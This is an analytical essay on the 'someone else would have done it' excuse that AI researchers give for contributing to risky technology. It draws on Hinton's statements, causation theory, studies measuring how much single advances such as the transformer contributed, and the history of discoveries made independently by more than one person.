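# Incremental Contribution and the "Someone Else Would Do It" Excuse in AI Research

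## The excuse, its four versions and the concepts needed to judge it

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the loosely brain-like mathematical models behind today's chatbots. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that it was hard to keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

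Hinton gave a fuller version in December 2025, when the media executive Jany Hejuan Zhao asked him at a conference whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into danger. According to *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025), he replied that many people had developed AI together. He said that things would have taken much longer without a few scientists like Newton and Einstein, but that without him the delay might have been "a week or two".

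Scientists reasoned this way long before modern AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover saw that if this defence works, it is hard to name a wrong act it would not excuse, since even a hired killer can truthfully say that someone else would take the job. But he also thought the argument was very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts wholly or mainly by their consequences.

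"The excuse" here means any claim by which a researcher denies or reduces their responsibility on the grounds that the outcome did not depend on them. It presupposes that there is something to excuse, and people disagree sharply about whether there is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Geoffrey Hinton's predictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton answered him and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In an interview recorded in December 2024, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton called it crazy to say that all will be fine and just as crazy to say that AI will inevitably take over. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that by November 2026 Hinton saw a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity.

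We therefore need to judge how strong the excuse is if the work does contribute to serious harm, whether that harm is extinction or something less severe, such as a wave of cyber-attacks. A researcher who expects no such harm does not need the excuse, because that expectation is a better defence.

### Four claims

When Hinton points to the many people who built AI together, he is making the small-contribution claim, that his part is too small to matter. When he says that somebody else would have done it, he is making the replacement claim. The two sound alike, but either can be true without the other. A commuter who drives to work adds very little to the city's smog, and nobody else starts driving because she switches to the bus. The pilot of a plane that carries one devastating bomb contributes enormously, even if a second crew may be standing by to fly the mission instead.

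The two claims therefore need different evidence. Testing the small-contribution claim depends on knowing how a field's progress is divided among the people who make it, whether into thousands of small steps or a few large ones. For the replacement claim, it helps to know who else was close to the same result and how far behind they were. Glover made much the same distinction. He treated the thought that my act will make little difference separately from the thought that it will make none, and he put "someone else will do it" in the second category.

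The worse-replacement claim is more ambitious. It holds that if I step aside, someone less careful will do the work, so it is better that I do it. Hinton, who favors slowing down, described the choice behind this claim to Kennedy without endorsing the claim. One option is to join a company like Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which he thinks worries more about safety than its rivals, and hope that it develops advanced AI first. The other is to try to slow everyone down. The claim isn't true just because a replacement exists. If a bailiff refuses to carry out an eviction, the firm sends another, who may be just as gentle. Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence of how the likely substitute would behave compared with the careful person, and of how the careful person's joining affects everyone else's pace.

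Two days after the *New York Times* published its interview with him, Hinton told a conference audience that, with companies and countries in competition, the development of this technology was "just inevitable", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The inevitability claim is that the technology will arrive whatever people do, even if they all act together. The replacement claim does not establish this. In a fishing fleet, each skipper can truthfully say that the other boats will take whatever fish she leaves, but if the whole fleet stays in harbour, the stock recovers. Inevitability does not establish replacement either, or at least not prompt replacement. Physicists would presumably have discovered relativity without Einstein, but on Hinton's own view they would have done so a good deal later.

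The evidence that bears on inevitability concerns agreements, enforcement, and technologies that people have managed to hold back. In the same talk, Hinton said that everyone faces the same threat from AI and so ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it. That is consistent with his other remark only if "inevitable" meant inevitable while the competition lasts, which is a much weaker claim.

### The argument in premises

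Set out as an argument, the excuse looks like this:

1. The outcome would have been the same without my act.
2. I am responsible only for what my act changes.
3. So I am not responsible for the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Line 1 is the factual premise and line 2 is the moral premise.

If true, the replacement and inevitability claims directly support the factual premise. The small-contribution claim supports only the weaker premise that the outcome would have been *almost* the same, which implies that the researcher bears a little responsibility. Concluding that the researcher bears none would require a further principle. The worse-replacement claim changes the factual premise to "the outcome would have been worse without my act" and the conclusion to a bolder one, that the researcher deserves some credit.

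Whether a person's act changes the outcome depends on how one describes the outcome. Hardly anyone's act changes whether the world gets powerful AI at some point, but many people's acts might change when it arrives, which company builds it, or what safeguards it has. Strictly speaking, even getting it a week or two earlier or later is a different outcome.

Arguments against the factual premise appear in the sections on large and small advances in AI, whether someone else would have made the same discovery, worse replacements, and inevitability. Arguments against the moral premise appear in the sections on tiny contributions, harm that would have happened anyway, and complicity.

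The moral premise is appealing. Courts in the English-speaking world commonly apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, the test seems to capture something people care about when they hold someone responsible, namely whether the act changed what happened. Some formal work uses a stricter condition. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a person counts as responsible only if they could have done something that would have prevented the outcome no matter what everyone else did.

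### Causing an outcome and making a difference to it

An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on that idea, but he also saw that an act can cause an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, both want the last slice of cake. Ana eats it, but if she hadn't, Ben would have eaten it a minute later. Ana caused the plate to be empty that evening without making a difference to whether it was empty. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one act causes an outcome that a waiting alternative would otherwise have caused.

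In the standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, while B sees A pull the trigger and holds fire. The death does not depend on A's act, since B would otherwise have fired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how Lewis showed that A is still the killer by looking at the steps in between. The bullet would not be in mid-air if A had not taken aim. By the time it is in mid-air, B has already stood down, so without that bullet the dictator would live. A chain of dependence therefore runs from A to the death, and none runs from B. A researcher who publishes first, while a rival drops the same project on hearing the news, is in A's position. She did the work, even if somebody else would otherwise have done it.

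In overdetermination, several acts together are more than enough for the outcome, so no single one is needed. Unlike in pre-emption, nobody is waiting in reserve. If five people push a stalled car that any three of them could move, the car would still roll if one of them stopped pushing. The moral premise implies that none of the five is responsible for moving the car, which is odd given that their pushing moved it. Lewis thought that reactions to some cases of this kind, such as several assassins whose bullets each suffice to kill, are too unclear to test a theory, but courts still have to decide such cases. In Anglo-American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two culpable people are both liable when either one's act would have sufficed alone. In pre-emption cases, the law holds the person whose act did the harm liable, but not the one who was waiting.

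All these examples assume that we know what would have happened otherwise. A researcher deciding whether to take a job does not know this. Lewis extended his theory to such cases with the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely the bomb is to explode. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off on the low setting too, but Lewis still counts turning the dial as a cause, because without it the explosion would have been much less likely.

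The useful notion for making decisions is expected effect, which is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. If a candle left burning overnight has a one in a thousand chance of starting a fire that costs £300,000, leaving it alight has an expected cost of £300, even though it costs nothing on nearly every night. In Glover's example of voting, someone who knew exactly how everyone else would vote would have no reason to vote for the sake of the result, unless their vote would make or break a tie. The case for voting gets stronger as the result becomes less certain.

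The same calculation applies to the replacement claim. If a researcher is 95 per cent sure that somebody else would publish the same method just as soon, there is still a 5 per cent chance that stepping aside would change something, and 5 per cent of a very large effect is still large. The calculation has to include benefits as well as harms, since a method may speed up both medical research and cyber-attacks. It also has to use what the researcher could know beforehand. "Somebody else would have done it", said decades later, is a claim about what would actually have happened, and it may be true even if the researcher had little reason to expect it at the time.

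### Wrongdoing, blame and what a person owes now

Someone who says "somebody else would have done it" may mean that the act was not wrong, or that it was wrong but they are not to blame. Hinton called it an "excuse", which suggests the second meaning. He said only that he *consoled* himself with it, which suggests that he was not sure of it.

A person can do something wrong without deserving blame for it. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle is one example. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists conditions that writers on responsibility have proposed as necessary for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The nurse meets the wrongdoing condition but not the knowledge condition.

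Hinton's answer of December 2025 relies on the knowledge condition as well as on the excuse. In the transcript published in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says he has no guilty regret, meaning regret for something one knew at the time was wrong. He says that when he was helping to develop AI, he expected it to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks, and that with the same knowledge he would do the same again. This defence does not depend on how much difference he made. If sound, it would cover even a Newton of AI whose absence would have set the field back by decades, while the no-difference defence, if sound, would cover even someone who foresaw everything. Each defence therefore needs its own argument, and a listener who hears them together may not notice that neither has been established.

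The plea of ignorance also has limits. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says he wishes he had thought about the threat sooner and notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had already hinted at it in the early 1950s. People who join the field in 2026 can hardly plead ignorance. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for military uses they could reasonably foresee, even if they never wanted them, though taking steps to make those uses less likely may absolve them.

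A person can have obligations now even if they were not at fault. A driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of her own still has to stop and help, even if the car behind would have hit him a second later. Hinton told Zhao that at 77 he sees his mission as warning people about the risks of AI, and that he would encourage very good young researchers to work on making it safe. He can hold that view whether his absence would have delayed the field by two weeks or ten years.

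## Whether AI progress comes from many small advances or a few large ones

Hinton guesses that the field of AI would have lost "a week or two" without him. The claim that each researcher contributes little is only as reliable as such guesses about individuals.

Researchers have tried to measure how much single advances contribute, mostly by studying language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their results disagree, and two careful estimates of one invention's contribution differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

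### How to measure a better method

Developers can improve a language model by using more compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, or by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures improvement in the methods, and it rises when a given level of performance takes less compute to reach. Suppose that reaching a certain test score took 1,000 units of compute in 2020, and that a new method reaches it with 250 in 2022. The new method is four times as efficient. If the developers also double their compute from 1,000 to 2,000 units, they get a model that would have taken 8,000 units with the old method. The extra compute accounts for a factor of two in that eightfold gain, and the new method for a factor of four.

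Because such factors multiply, they are easier to count in doublings. An eightfold gain is three doublings, and the better method supplied two of them, or 67 per cent. When researchers say that an invention accounts for 20 or 70 per cent of progress, they usually mean a share of doublings.

Real history is messier, since methods, budgets and training texts all changed together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, pulled them apart statistically. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, each recording how well a model predicted a standard collection of text, and started from an established formula for a model's prediction error:

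L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters on the right are constants. A bigger model or more text lowers the error L towards a floor E, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues then assumed that the usefulness of each parameter and each word of text grows by a constant percentage per year. If a 2022 model does better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attributed the difference to this growth, which they counted as progress in methods.

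By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the data also fit anything from five to fourteen months. At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, or about 14 doublings. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, or 20 doublings, so more than half of the progress came from using more compute.

The eight-month figure can also be used to quantify Hinton's remark. At that pace, a method that makes training 2 to 4 per cent more efficient is worth a week or two of progress, and a 20 per cent improvement is worth about two months. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* later estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would shorten those times by about two fifths. Losing a contribution would delay the field by these amounts only if nobody else made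 up the gap.

### What the transformer was worth

The obvious candidate for a large step is the transformer, a network design that eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Today's language models are built on it. The leading design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. It can connect the last sentence with the first only if that summary kept the right detail. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word, through a mechanism called attention. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

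Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer made training 7.2 times as efficient, with a plausible range from about 3 to 46. That is about 3 of the 14 doublings in efficiency they estimated over nine years, or 20 per cent of the progress in methods. This is a large share for one paper, but the remaining 80 per cent came from other work.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different figure by retraining old and new designs side by side. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer parts with older versions, including the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the newer parts improved on the older ones by a factor of less than 1.5.

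Then they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending both trends to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gave the transformer a lead of about 77-fold. At the amounts used in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer alone gave a 352-fold gain. In total they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer supplied 8.5 of these (72 per cent), one other change 1.9, and everything else together 1.4.

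That other change corrected a mistake. Developers can use a training budget for a bigger model or for more text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, recommended using most of any increase for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model named Chinchilla to demonstrate this. The two rules hardly differ at small budgets, but the difference increases as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues had to assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

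The studies' percentages differ because they disagree about the value of the transformer, and specifically about whether a method's value can change with scale. They also disagree about the total gain, but this doesn't explain the difference, since even against Ho's total of 22,000, a 352-fold gain would be 59 per cent of the doublings.

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, because its error falls more steeply as compute rises. Ho's equation could barely capture this, since it applied the same proportional reduction in error, 4.6 per cent, at every size. The estimated gain therefore rises only from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations to 7.2-fold at a budget a thousand times larger. Any further gain would have been counted as part of the general yearly trend or the effect of bigger budgets. Ho and colleagues warned that their figure could be too low if the transformer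 was what allowed developers to use so much compute productively.

### How much weight the 72 per cent can bear

Direct comparison is the better way to measure the value of one invention, but the 72 per cent figure rests on a very long extrapolation. Anson Ho made this point in a reply, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho accepted that a handful of methods that improve with scale might explain much of the measured progress. But the LSTMs in the experiment used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the estimate assumes that the trend holds for about five more powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller, and the two big steps still made up most of the gain. They also concede that few people have worked out how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The first version of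 their paper, quoted in a forum comment titled *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the revised figure. The share of the two big steps hardly changed between versions, from 89 to 88 per cent, so the ranking of the advances looks more reliable than the multipliers.

Neither study isolates the effect of better training text, which may be the larger omission. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. At the largest training budget they tried, better text gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better recipes. All the recipes were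 transformers, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the switch from LSTMs. It suggests that in the years after that switch, much of the credit belongs to people who gathered, cleaned and filtered text. Patel and Han caution that small models like theirs benefit most from careful filtering, and that the main value of the newer recipes may have been to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't show.

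*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on who contributed what since ChatGPT. It splits the performance of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, into the effects of compute, methods shared across the field, methods particular to one company, and factors particular to a single model. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Shared methods made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Among smaller models, however, some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as minor developers did, and models from the same company could differ 41-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla both came before this period, so the study doesn't count either as progress. It covers only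 later refinements, whose effect looks small next to the growth in compute.

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule Chinchilla corrected, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had generally overestimated the number. Kaplan's conclusion differs from that of Mertens and colleagues partly because their data stop in early 2025. But if outsiders overestimate compute, any study that relies on their estimates will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

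Kaplan's example of such a method is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from feedback. This may prove to be another large step, or several small steps under one name. Gundlach and colleagues, whose own analysis stops at 2023, cite an estimate that the move to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Anthropic gave no figures for what each method contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). OpenAI's figures also show a sudden change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A large discovery could produce such a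 change, but so could a jump in compute, and a plot of error against release date can't separate the two.

Even when developers publish their methods, they seldom show how much each one added. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly available language models and found 73 claims to a new design or training method. For 19 of them, the developers had trained the model with and without the new part, with everything else unchanged. For another 20 they offered a comparison in which other things also changed, and for 34 they offered none. These counts are approximate because language models did the coding, and an untested idea may still work. But Türkoğlu also cites an earlier experiment in which Narang and colleagues tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared program and found that most did not help. Quite a few published improvements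 may have added nothing, so the people behind them may have contributed even less than the small-contribution claim implies.

### A contest in which every step is public

The NanoGPT speedrun is an example of progress through small steps. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set it up as an open contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so any time saved comes from better methods or engineering. Contestants build on the previous record's code. The first entry, dated 28 May 2024 in the record history that ecosyste.ms reproduces, took 45 minutes. In June 2026, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61*, an AI system from Recursive SI brought the time down to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster.

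One three-month stretch of the contest involved sixteen changes, which *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists with a rough saving for each. Seven of them give the flavour:

| Change | Rough saving |
|---|---|
| Varying how far back the model looks as training proceeds | 4 seconds |
| Mixing different batch sizes, the amount of text behind each update | 4 seconds |
| Flash Attention 3, a faster routine for computing attention | 3 seconds |
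| Lining up training passages with the documents they come from | 3 seconds |
| Removing part of the first layer | 1.5 seconds |
| Loading the next text while the chips work on the current one | 1.5 seconds |
| Storing more of the numbers in a shorter format | 0.5 seconds |

All sixteen savings add up to 28 seconds, and the largest is a seventh of that. Here the small-contribution claim describes the facts well.

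The number of seconds a change saves depends heavily on when it arrives, though. The AI system's record cut a little over 2 seconds, or 3 per cent, from a time of 79.7 seconds. A 3 per cent improvement at the very start, when a run took 45 minutes, would have saved 80 seconds, which is longer than the whole run took by June 2026. Savings are also hard to attribute when changes arrive together. The varying window, Flash Attention 3 and the lining-up of documents all went into the shared code at least partly through the same submission, so any split of the 10 seconds they saved is a matter of judgement.

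Controlled experiments also show that gains interact. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured for individual improvements and got 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from text and 3.7-fold gain from recipes would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint improvement they measured works out at about 15-fold over the six years.

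If every inventor claimed the gain measured for their own change, the claims would add up to more than the total progress. They can also add up to less in cases of overdetermination, where two changes do the same job. Removing either one alone then loses almost nothing, but removing both sets the model back a long way. Formulas exist for dividing the total, but the experiments alone don't determine each person's share.

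The speedrun can't show how the whole field advances, because its rules favour small steps. It started with a transformer, and since everyone trains a model of the same small size, an idea that helps only in large models can't win. Some of its advances have spread beyond the speedrun, however. Jordan and other contestants developed an optimizer called Muon for it, and by August 2025 Millidge saw Muon starting to replace the standard optimizer. The seconds Muon cut from a hobbyists' record greatly understate its importance.

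Much of the remaining work may not need a person. When the company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the speedrun, the agents tuned settings and combined known methods very well, but had to wait for new ideas from human records.

### Who can say that their part was small

The claim holds up for most researchers. A typical improvement in Gundlach's tests was worth less than a factor of 1.5, or under five months of progress at the pace Ho estimated, and a team usually shares the credit. An engineer who tunes one component of a model alongside hundreds of colleagues accounts for only days of progress.

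The claim that each researcher contributes only a little does not hold for the eight people who designed the transformer. On Gundlach's figures, their paper and the Chinchilla paper, which had 22 names on it, account for 88 per cent of the doublings that the study could trace. On Ho's much lower estimate, the transformer was still worth nearly two years of the whole field's progress in methods, or almost three months per person if simply divided by eight. Whether someone else would have found it soon afterwards is a separate question that belongs to the replacement claim.

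The claim that "my part is small" also fails for some people who have invented nothing. If larger budgets accounted for more than half of the progress, the people who set them have a great deal of influence. Multiplying a training budget by ten adds 3.3 doublings, while a typical improvement in method adds fewer than 0.6. An executive who can raise the money for such a run, or refuse to, has a weaker case for making the claim than nearly anyone on the research team.

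Inventors may not be able to tell at the time whether their advance is small or large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who publishes it after a small experiment can honestly call it minor, but it becomes major once other people buy enough chips to use it at a larger scale. Anyone who estimates the expected effect of their research in advance therefore has to include the small chance that it becomes as important as the transformer.

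The transformer also built on earlier work. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to recurrent translation networks, the family that includes LSTMs. The Google team kept the attention and removed the recurrence. Using earlier work does not make their own contribution small, because its effect is the difference it made to a field that already had the parts. But the people who supplied those parts contributed more than their own results showed. One of them was Hinton, who published layer normalisation with Jimmy Ba and Jamie Ryan Kiros in 2016. It steadies the training of a network, and they found it especially useful for recurrent ones. The Google team built it into every layer of the transformer, and nearly all large language models still use it or a close variant.

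## Whether someone else would have made the same discovery, and how much later

If the eight designers of the transformer had left the field in 2016, somebody else would probably have built something like it eventually. The "someone else would do it" excuse also requires the delay to be short, since a week's delay would have changed almost nothing, but a ten-year delay would have changed a great deal. The claim that a researcher is replaceable is therefore vague unless it includes an estimate of how long the discovery would have been delayed.

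Nobody can observe how AI research would have gone after 2017 without "Attention Is All You Need". The closest evidence comes from discoveries that two people made independently, because the gap between the two dates gives a rough idea of how long the world would have waited without the first person.

### Discoveries made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, uses these cases to show how common close races are.

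In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He called such cases "multiples" and proposed that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, so the ones that need a special explanation are those only one person ever made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and science went without them until other scientists made the same discoveries.

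Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if a funder cuts the number of scientists working on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He also thought that other people would eventually make all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them.

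### What the lists count and what they leave out

A list of multiples exaggerates how replaceable scientists are if it includes findings that merely resemble each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to pick out likely simultaneous discoveries, and its researchers then checked 80 highly cited papers by hand. Only 34 were independent discoveries. For another 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, and the remaining 16 did not qualify.

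Merton had 264 cases, whereas Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles and concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples. But their test of sameness is loose. They treat two papers as versions of one discovery if both displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors tend to cite the newer work without the older. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who reached equivalent results in logic by different routes in 1936, are a convincing pair. Li and colleagues also pair Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix with the one by Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence, so we can learn little from the two papers about how long either team would have taken alone. Li and colleagues also concede that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen, and the replacement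 claim depends mostly on that timing.

The lists also leave out discoveries that nobody else made, so Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases could be most of the important inventions or a small fraction of them. Publication creates a bias in the other direction. Once the transformer was public, nobody had a reason to invent it again, so the lack of a second independent invention does not show that no rival was close. Merton regarded a lone discovery as a multiple that publication had cut short. He may have been right, but this view makes his hypothesis very hard to refute.

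Even when someone else does make the same discovery, it can take a long time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem, a founding result of theoretical computer science, among simultaneous discoveries. But it also discusses two theorems that link a solid's surface area and volume to the path of a centre of mass. Pappus found them around AD 300, and Paul Guldin found them again about 1,300 years later, in the early seventeenth century.

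### Two cases from machine learning

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each example, such as a photograph of a face, into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the face from them. Given new numbers, it produces new faces. But the network has to draw some of those numbers at random, and the corrections that training sends back through it can't pass through a random draw.

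Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, solved this with a small change. To get a number z from a distribution with average μ and spread σ, they drew plain noise ε and computed z = μ + σε instead of sampling z directly. Because the noise doesn't depend on μ or σ, training can adjust both in the usual way. The following month, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra posted the same idea in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014). Kingma and Welling acknowledged in a later version of their paper that the other team had worked independently. Both teams tested their method on the same sets of handwritten digits and face photographs, and compared it with wake-sleep, a method Hinton and colleagues had published in 1995. Kingma and Welling also credited Salimans and Knowles with a similar change of variables in 2013.

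The other case is speculative decoding, a way to make a language model generate text faster. Normally a large model has to run once for every word or piece of a word. Here, a small model drafts several words ahead, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey of the field, credits teams led by Yaniv Leviathan and Charlie Chen with concurrent versions that speed up the model without changing the quality of its text. Mitchell Stern and colleagues had pioneered the draft-and-check approach some years before. Both later teams worked for Google's parent company, so this case is weaker evidence about how soon an outside rival would have made the same discovery.

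In these cases, someone else made the same discovery within a month or a few months. They were included in this section for that reason, so they can't show what is typical. They do suggest that a short wait is likely when several skilled groups are working on a problem they all recognise, with the same tools and test data. The transformer fits that description less well. Attention had been available since 2014, but three years passed before anyone built a language model's whole design around it. We can't tell from this how much longer someone else would have taken, but it counts against the idea that the next step was obvious to everybody.

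### Making language models forget, and watching them reinvent

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (first posted in April 2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues found a way to rerun discovery with language models in place of scientists. They chose 20 classic algorithms and trained three models to stop recalling them, one algorithm at a time. During this training, a second model judged the answers and rewarded those that were readable but revealed nothing about the target algorithm.

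Then they set the forgetful model a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only with an algorithm about as efficient as the missing one. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the task was to find shortest routes through a network in a number of steps that grows with the square of the network's size. The model could run code, submit a solution, read a diagnosis of what had gone wrong and try again. Each algorithm got 128 attempts per model. These are some of the success rates without hints, in per cent:

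| Algorithm and its purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane: find the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 96 | 83 | 98 |
| Dijkstra: find the shortest routes through a network | 56 | 9 | 88 |
| Prim: connect every point of a network at the lowest cost | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Strassen: multiply grids of numbers with fewer steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 30 | 7 | 35 |

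Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. A general hint about the approach took one model from 0 to 84 per cent on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, another method for shortest routes, and step-by-step hints raised the two better averages to about 73 per cent. A scientist who hears roughly what a rival is doing gets a general hint of this kind, so a discovery can become easier for others to make before anyone publishes it.

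The results for Prim's algorithm illustrate Merton's point about numbers. Gemma succeeded in about 3 per cent of attempts. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 27 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 96 per cent chance. So a discovery that depends on luck in a small field can be close to certain in a crowded one.

The experiment could have overstated or understated the models' ability to reinvent algorithms. The three models still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 18 to 28 per cent of test answers after being made to forget it, so some apparent reinventions may have been memories. But the forgetting procedure also lowered Gemma's average score on a mathematics contest from 82 to 68 per cent, and this damage may explain some failures. The models were also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what the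 best systems of December 2026 would find. The researchers also gave the models the problem and told them how fast the solution had to be, whereas an inventor has to choose the problem and doesn't know whether a faster solution exists.

### Working out the delay

Suppose that a team finds a method that makes training 1 per cent more efficient. How much sooner does everything after it arrive? Epoch AI's central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year. On that assumption, after t years a given amount of compute goes 6ᵗ times as far as it did at the start. A lasting gain g multiplies this by 1 + g. If the gain brings a capability forward by d years, then

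(1 + g) × 6ᵗ⁻ᵈ = 6ᵗ, and so d = ln(1 + g) / ln 6

For a gain of 1 per cent, this is 0.00995 / 1.792, or 0.0056 of a year, which is two days. A gain of 7 per cent gives two weeks, the upper end of Hinton's guess about himself. The result does not depend on t, so a capability ten years away arrives earlier by the same number of days as one a month away.

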